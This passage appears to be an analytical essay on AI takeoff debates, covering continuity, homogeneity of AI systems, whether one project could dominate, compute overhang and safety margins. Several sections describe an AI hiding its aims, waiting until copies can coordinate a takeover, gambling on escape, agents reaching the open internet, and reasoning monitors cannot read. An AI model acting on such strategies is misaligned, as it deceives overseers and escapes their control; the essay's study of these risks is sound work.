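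Martin wrote that how long AI takes matters more than whether its progress is continuous. A reader disagreed, arguing that jumps determine which lines of research can work at all, while the amount of time has very little influence on that choice. They were answering different questions. Jumps matter most for choosing a method, since a smooth takeoff calls for the same sort of method whether it lasts two years or ten, but the length of the takeoff matters for whether that method will be ready in time.

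### Whether the AIs will be alike

Gradual progress helps less if every AI has the same hidden fault. In 2020 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that the similarity of AI systems matters more than the speed or continuity of takeoff, and he expected the most advanced ones to be alike. He predicted that most organisations would license the first powerful AI rather than train their own, because copying a trained AI is cheap. A government that insisted on its own would copy the recipe that worked, because a failed training run is expensive. Each AI would then help to build the next and pass on its alignment, good or bad. Smaller and more reckless developers would eventually catch up with the first powerful AI, but by then the leading systems would be far ahead.

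He pointed out that this could all happen in a slow, smooth takeoff with many competing developers. If it did, well-aligned AIs would probably never have to fight badly aligned ones, since nearly all AIs would be well aligned or nearly all would be badly aligned. He also thought people would be unlikely to get a warning from an AI that hides its aims. An AI that expects a rival with different goals to replace it might take a risky chance and get caught, but one whose successors will probably share its goals can wait until all the copies can act together. Developers would then have to get the first advanced AI right, just as in a sudden takeoff.

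A critic replied that AIs with the same basic design could still differ a great deal, because companies adapt them to different tasks with different data. He listed five ways in which people might discover a deceptive AI:

- The AI is so incompetent that it does something plainly bad.
- It tries to deceive people and fails.
- It expects its developers to replace it and gambles on a plan that it knows is weak.
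- A person demonstrates the problem.
- Another AI exposes it.

The critic thought similarity would reduce only the last of these, unless the AIs also jumped from barely deceiving anyone to coordinating a takeover. Hubinger answered that similarity also makes the failed attempt and the gamble less likely, and that his argument doesn't depend on such a jump. He agreed that similarity wouldn't stop a person from demonstrating the problem, or developers from catching a clumsy deceiver during training.

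The critic has the stronger argument about the early stages. AIs have to coordinate badly before they can coordinate perfectly, and because they are similar, a fault in one copy is evidence about all of them. In 2026, OpenAI's staff saw agents reach the open internet weeks before the breach at Hugging Face, so AIs do misbehave clumsily enough for people to notice. But those agents weren't patiently hiding a long-term aim, so the episode doesn't test Hubinger's main worry. If that kind of AI appeared, many similar copies would make mistakes almost as hard to correct in a smooth takeoff as in a sudden one.

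### Whether present work will still apply

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research wrote in 2022 that he had only just realized how much a slow takeoff should change what safety researchers do. If takeoff is fast, the risk never becomes much more obvious than it is today, so the people who already worry about catastrophe will do most of the research on preventing it. If takeoff is slow, systems too weak to cause a catastrophe will show many of the same problems as dangerous ones, and companies will work hard on them for commercial reasons. In that case, researchers who worry now should look for the parts of this work that industry will neglect. Shlegeris described this as a strange collaboration across time with the much larger group who will one day build powerful AI and may be too careless.

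As a result, he changed his mind about some well-known proposals, such as using existing AI to help people judge a new AI's answers. He came to think companies would do simple versions of this anyway, because they would already be using AI to answer their other questions. Researchers who work out how far such methods can go are therefore closer to forecasting what industry will do than to proposing something it would never have tried.

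Shlegeris's argument depends on whether weaker AI matters to the world before AGI arrives. If AI had little effect for three years and then transformed everything in a month, companies would have had no reason to do the work. A quick takeoff with large early effects would give them a reason, though perhaps not enough time.

One critic thought companies would mostly learn to hide their problems. Developers train AI partly on people's ratings of its answers, which can reward an answer that only looks good. Companies also keep fixing the faults that customers see and complain about until the complaints stop. The critic compared this to Facebook's news feed, which the company had a reason to change when users disliked the results of ranking posts by clicks. It would have had no such reason to fix harms that users didn't notice or connect with the feed. Shlegeris answered that people would notice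 slight misalignment in products they used every day, and that small disasters would make the larger danger more obvious.

Another critic imagined engineers who make a self-driving car behave by adding 1,001 patches. Hardly any of those patches would help with a different AI, so an industry that patched all its systems this way could come close to AGI without learning anything useful about it. A third argued that early work is valuable even if takeoff is sure to be slow. If safety research takes a year longer than takeoff, it fails no matter how long takeoff lasts, and adding researchers can't always speed it up. Everyone able to build a dangerous AI would also have to accept the results, which could take a long time, as scientists took decades to accept plate tectonics.

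How well safety work transfers to later systems depends mainly on how much they resemble present ones, and a smooth trend doesn't guarantee that they will. Byrnes expects a new kind of AI to replace language models, and Greenblatt thinks its early versions would join the existing trend. If both are right, the trend could stay smooth while much of the safety work became obsolete. For example, OpenAI's monitors would be much less useful if a successor scored only slightly higher but reasoned in a form that people can't read.

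### One winner or many

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argued that one project could dominate even if progress is continuous. People often conclude the opposite, because rivals would always be only slightly behind and could combine against the leader. Kokotajlo accepted a slogan he had heard from Christiano, that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. He still saw at least a 30% chance that one project, or one AI, would gain the ability to take over the world. He worried more about an AI that its makers couldn't control than about a human group using that ability.

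Kokotajlo began by imagining wars between countries from different periods. He guessed that the Germany of 1939 stood about 400 Elo points above the whole world of 1910, a gap at which the stronger chess player wins about 90% of the time. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and planes built thirty years apart would have been badly mismatched. He concluded that a country thirty years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. When technology moves 10 times faster, a lead of three years should be enough, and at 100 times faster, about four months.

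Kokotajlo thought a project could get that far ahead without inventing more than the rest of the world combined. If the rest of the world publishes a thousand discoveries a year and the leading project makes ten and keeps them secret, the leader can use 1,010 while its rivals can use only 1,000. He expected spying to speed up much less than technology, because people and institutions would still be keeping the secrets. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project, yet it needed four more years to make its own bomb. He also thought investors would support a secretive project for about five years without profits.

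In his story, the leading companies become secretive, and the best of them is one year ahead until spying and leaks cut its lead to six months. He equated those six months with 15 to 150 years during the Industrial Revolution, but at 10 to 100 times that era's speed, they equal only 5 to 50 years. By his own standard of thirty years, the lead is long enough only if progress is at least 60 times faster than it was then.

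Critics also questioned the historical comparisons. The Germany of 1939 depended on supplies that the world of 1910 couldn't provide, so its tanks might have run out of fuel. The US had an enormous lead in weapons when it invaded Afghanistan and still suffered a political defeat. Christiano argued that a project that sells nothing will fall behind, because it needs money for computers and has to trade for other companies' private inventions. He agreed, however, that a major world power could pull ahead and easily win a war, and that this would take less time as progress sped up.

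Kokotajlo himself found a more serious mistake. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explained that he had confused a lead in secret ideas with a lead in calendar time. If rivals find 100 ideas a year, a leader with 300 secret ideas is three years ahead. Once rivals find 1,000 a year, the same 300 ideas put the leader less than four months ahead. The table starts with a three-year lead and assumes that the number of secret ideas stays the same.

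| Speed of progress, compared with the start | Lead needed to dominate | Lead remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 30 years | 3 years |
| 10 times faster | 3 years | 3.6 months |
| 100 times faster | 3.6 months | 11 days |

At every speed, the leader has only a tenth of the lead it needs. Kokotajlo compared the projects to two cars speeding up as they join a motorway. If all projects keep all their ideas secret, they are like identical cars that set off three seconds apart and stay that way, even as the distance between them grows. If the leader gets 90% of its new ideas from public research, it's as though a strong wind were pushing both cars, and the gap in seconds becomes much smaller.

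He therefore gave up the claim that a project would have a reasonable chance of keeping its lead for several years. He still claimed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would probably be enough and that leads of this size are fairly common. He conceded that his corrected argument came close to supporting the opposite conclusion, since a takeoff spread among many projects tends to prevent domination. But he still thought domination was probably more likely than in the past, because spying wouldn't speed up as much as AI. He thought that a company doing 30% of the strategically important research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be able to dominate. It might gain control of a government through lobbying, activism and underhand methods instead of having to fight one.

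Progress is smooth in both the original argument and the corrected one, so continuity doesn't determine whether one project or many will win. That depends on how much of its progress the leader makes by itself. This matters for companies that use their own AI to build better AI, because they can keep the gains to themselves. If a leader made all its progress this way, its three-month lead would stay at three months even as its research sped up tenfold, and would then equal thirty months of progress at the old pace. Kokotajlo's mistake would matter much less in that case.

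### Governments, and the case for building sooner

The time governments have depends mostly on how fast AI improves. The EU needed two years and nine months to bring in rules for general-purpose models, which would be barely quick enough if AI improved a thousandfold in three years, even if a clear warning came on the first day. Continuous progress gives governments trends to react to, but so far they have responded more to incidents. Planning ahead is also harder if AI transforms society several times before it becomes dangerous, because policies written for today's institutions may be out of date when people need them.

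The case for building AGI soon, which two outsiders set out for Altman in 2023, has a slow and smooth takeoff as its goal. They agreed that a long wait followed by a gradual takeoff would be best. But they argued that a gradual takeoff is more likely if it starts early, while only a few developers are competing, all of them are Western, and most take AI risk seriously. Training also needs so much computing power that outsiders can tell who is doing it. They value time during takeoff highly because it lets researchers experiment on powerful systems and governments write rules for things they have seen.

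The argument also depends on compute overhang, the computing power that developers could use for AI but haven't yet. If developers hold their largest training runs at the same size for two years while the supply of chips grows 2.5-fold a year, they can immediately use about six times as much compute when they resume. If they had been increasing compute fivefold a year before the pause, this jump would recover nearly fourteen months of growth, so the two-year pause would delay them by only about ten months. This is a weakness of pausing training without also limiting the supply of chips.

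But a reader of the 2023 case pointed out that developers were far from the limit of what they could spend, so an early AGI would arrive while the overhang was still large. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage*, from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, predicts almost the reverse of what Altman does. If AI doesn't take over AI research until the 2040s, takeoff will probably be slower than if it does so sooner, and safety researchers will have had twenty more years to prepare. Another reader thought a long wait followed by a fast takeoff would be safest, because he feared a slow takeoff would increase commercial pressure to release unsafe systems.

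In the discussion of *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill denied believing that all will be well as long as AI stays on trend. He wanted to slow the period when AI rapidly improves itself, but had changed his mind several times about whether to speed up or slow down AI development now, and leaned towards speeding it up. People who agree that progress will be smooth can still disagree about whether to hurry, because they differ on overhang, on rivals and on when an extra year would be most useful.

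### Whether speed divided the camps more than smoothness

Issa Rice, who keeps a wiki of notes on AI safety, suspects that the camps did not disagree about the pace of takeoff or what happens during it. Issawiki's *Soft-hard takeoff* describes a scenario in which weaker AI gradually transforms the world until the best systems are slightly below human level. An AI then crosses some threshold and improves very quickly. Rice thinks Christiano mostly describes the years before the threshold, while Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky works, describe the time after it. If so, both could be right. The researcher Eric Drexler similarly expected any fast takeoff to begin in a world already far into a slow one.

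Rice finds that only some of the practical consequences Christiano drew from a slow takeoff hold in this mixed case. It would become obvious that AI was going to transform the world, and policy-makers would have time to respond. But experiments on weaker AI might not help, because AGI could work differently or be much harder to align. The first developer could also be far ahead of rivals who had only the weaker kind. These last two points depend on what happens at the threshold, so smooth progress before it doesn't determine them.

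Good evidence supports part of Rice's reading. Martin quotes Christiano as saying that safety researchers roughly agreed that progress would be very fast once AI reached human level, and disagreed mainly about what would come before. One person who often explained MIRI's views gave a similar account in the comments on Christiano's 2018 essay. In his summary, MIRI expected AGI to destroy or save the world within five years. He thought the argument with Christiano was less about months or years than about whether AI nearly as good as AGI would come first.

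The two sides also differed on pace. Christiano expected AI to need about a year, rather than weeks, to double its impact once it matched human researchers. In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky mainly expected economic growth of about 5% a year until everyone dies within seconds. This difference matters in practice because a year is enough time for companies to repeat experiments and for a government to hold an inquiry.

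If the doublings kept halving in length, as in Christiano's example, all of them together would take at most two years, less than the earlier guess of two years and nine months for correcting a problem. People who first noticed a problem at the crossover would therefore be too late on Christiano's figures as well as Yudkowsky's, unless limits on chips or experiments made the doublings take longer. Christiano is more hopeful mainly because he expects useful warnings before the crossover, in the period Rice singles out.

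Yudkowsky replies that the warnings wouldn't change the outcome, because people would misread them or fail to align the AI, and somebody would go ahead anyway. This prediction depends on how hard alignment is and how many developers are competing. One critic understood him to believe that even ten years of research with AGI to help would not be enough. Someone who believes that has little reason to care whether takeoff is smooth, or whether it lasts two years or eight.

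The critic disagreed with him, arguing that several years with AIs about as good as people at most remote work would make the danger far more obvious and give researchers many new ways to deal with it. This argument requires near-human AIs to exist for years before much stronger ones do. On this view, the number of years matters more than whether the trend is perfectly smooth. An AI that stayed near human level for three years and then jumped would give people more useful time than one that passed smoothly through the same range in three months.

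### What smooth progress is worth when time is short

Astral Codex Ten compares smooth, fast progress to the face of Mount Everest. No point is much higher or lower than a point a millimetre away, but nobody would want to ski down it. The comparison is a fair warning about speed, but smooth, fast progress is still preferable to a sudden jump that nobody sees coming.

A smooth trend helps because people can extrapolate it. A safety margin like the sixfold one in Anthropic's original policy protects people only if ability rarely jumps more than sixfold between tests. If it sometimes jumped twentyfold, a model could pass every test and its successor could already be dangerous, even if the two came five years apart. Testing three times as often would help if AI improved three times faster, but not against a jump between one model and the next.

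A smooth trend also lets researchers study the problem before it can kill them. Even with only eighteen months' warning, they could provoke the actual fault, try a repair and see whether it held in the next model. Ten years before an unforeseen jump would allow more time to think, train researchers and draft laws, but researchers would have nothing to test their ideas on. The eighteen months would probably be more useful for finding out whether a particular repair works, provided that the weaker AI has the same fault and isn't hiding it.

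Close rivals are a more doubtful advantage. A shared trend tends to shorten the leader's lead, so other companies or governments can often check its claims and resist it if it tries to seize power, but they can also pressure it to take risks. A commenter on Christiano's essay argued that a slow takeoff might be worse in this respect, because a well-aligned AI would have to compete with powerful AIs that weren't aligned. In a sudden takeoff, it would only have to be strong enough to stop people from building them. Christiano agreed that neither case was simply easier. He added that real events would be messier than both, so people should distrust a plan that works in only one.

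Continuity also makes slowing down more useful. If developers know that danger is probably another tenfold increase away and that no single step is likely to get them there, they can stop with some margin and spend the delay studying the model they have. If a jump could come at any time, they can't tell how close to the danger they have stopped. An extra year would still help them prepare, but they would have to pause much earlier to be equally confident that they had stopped in time.
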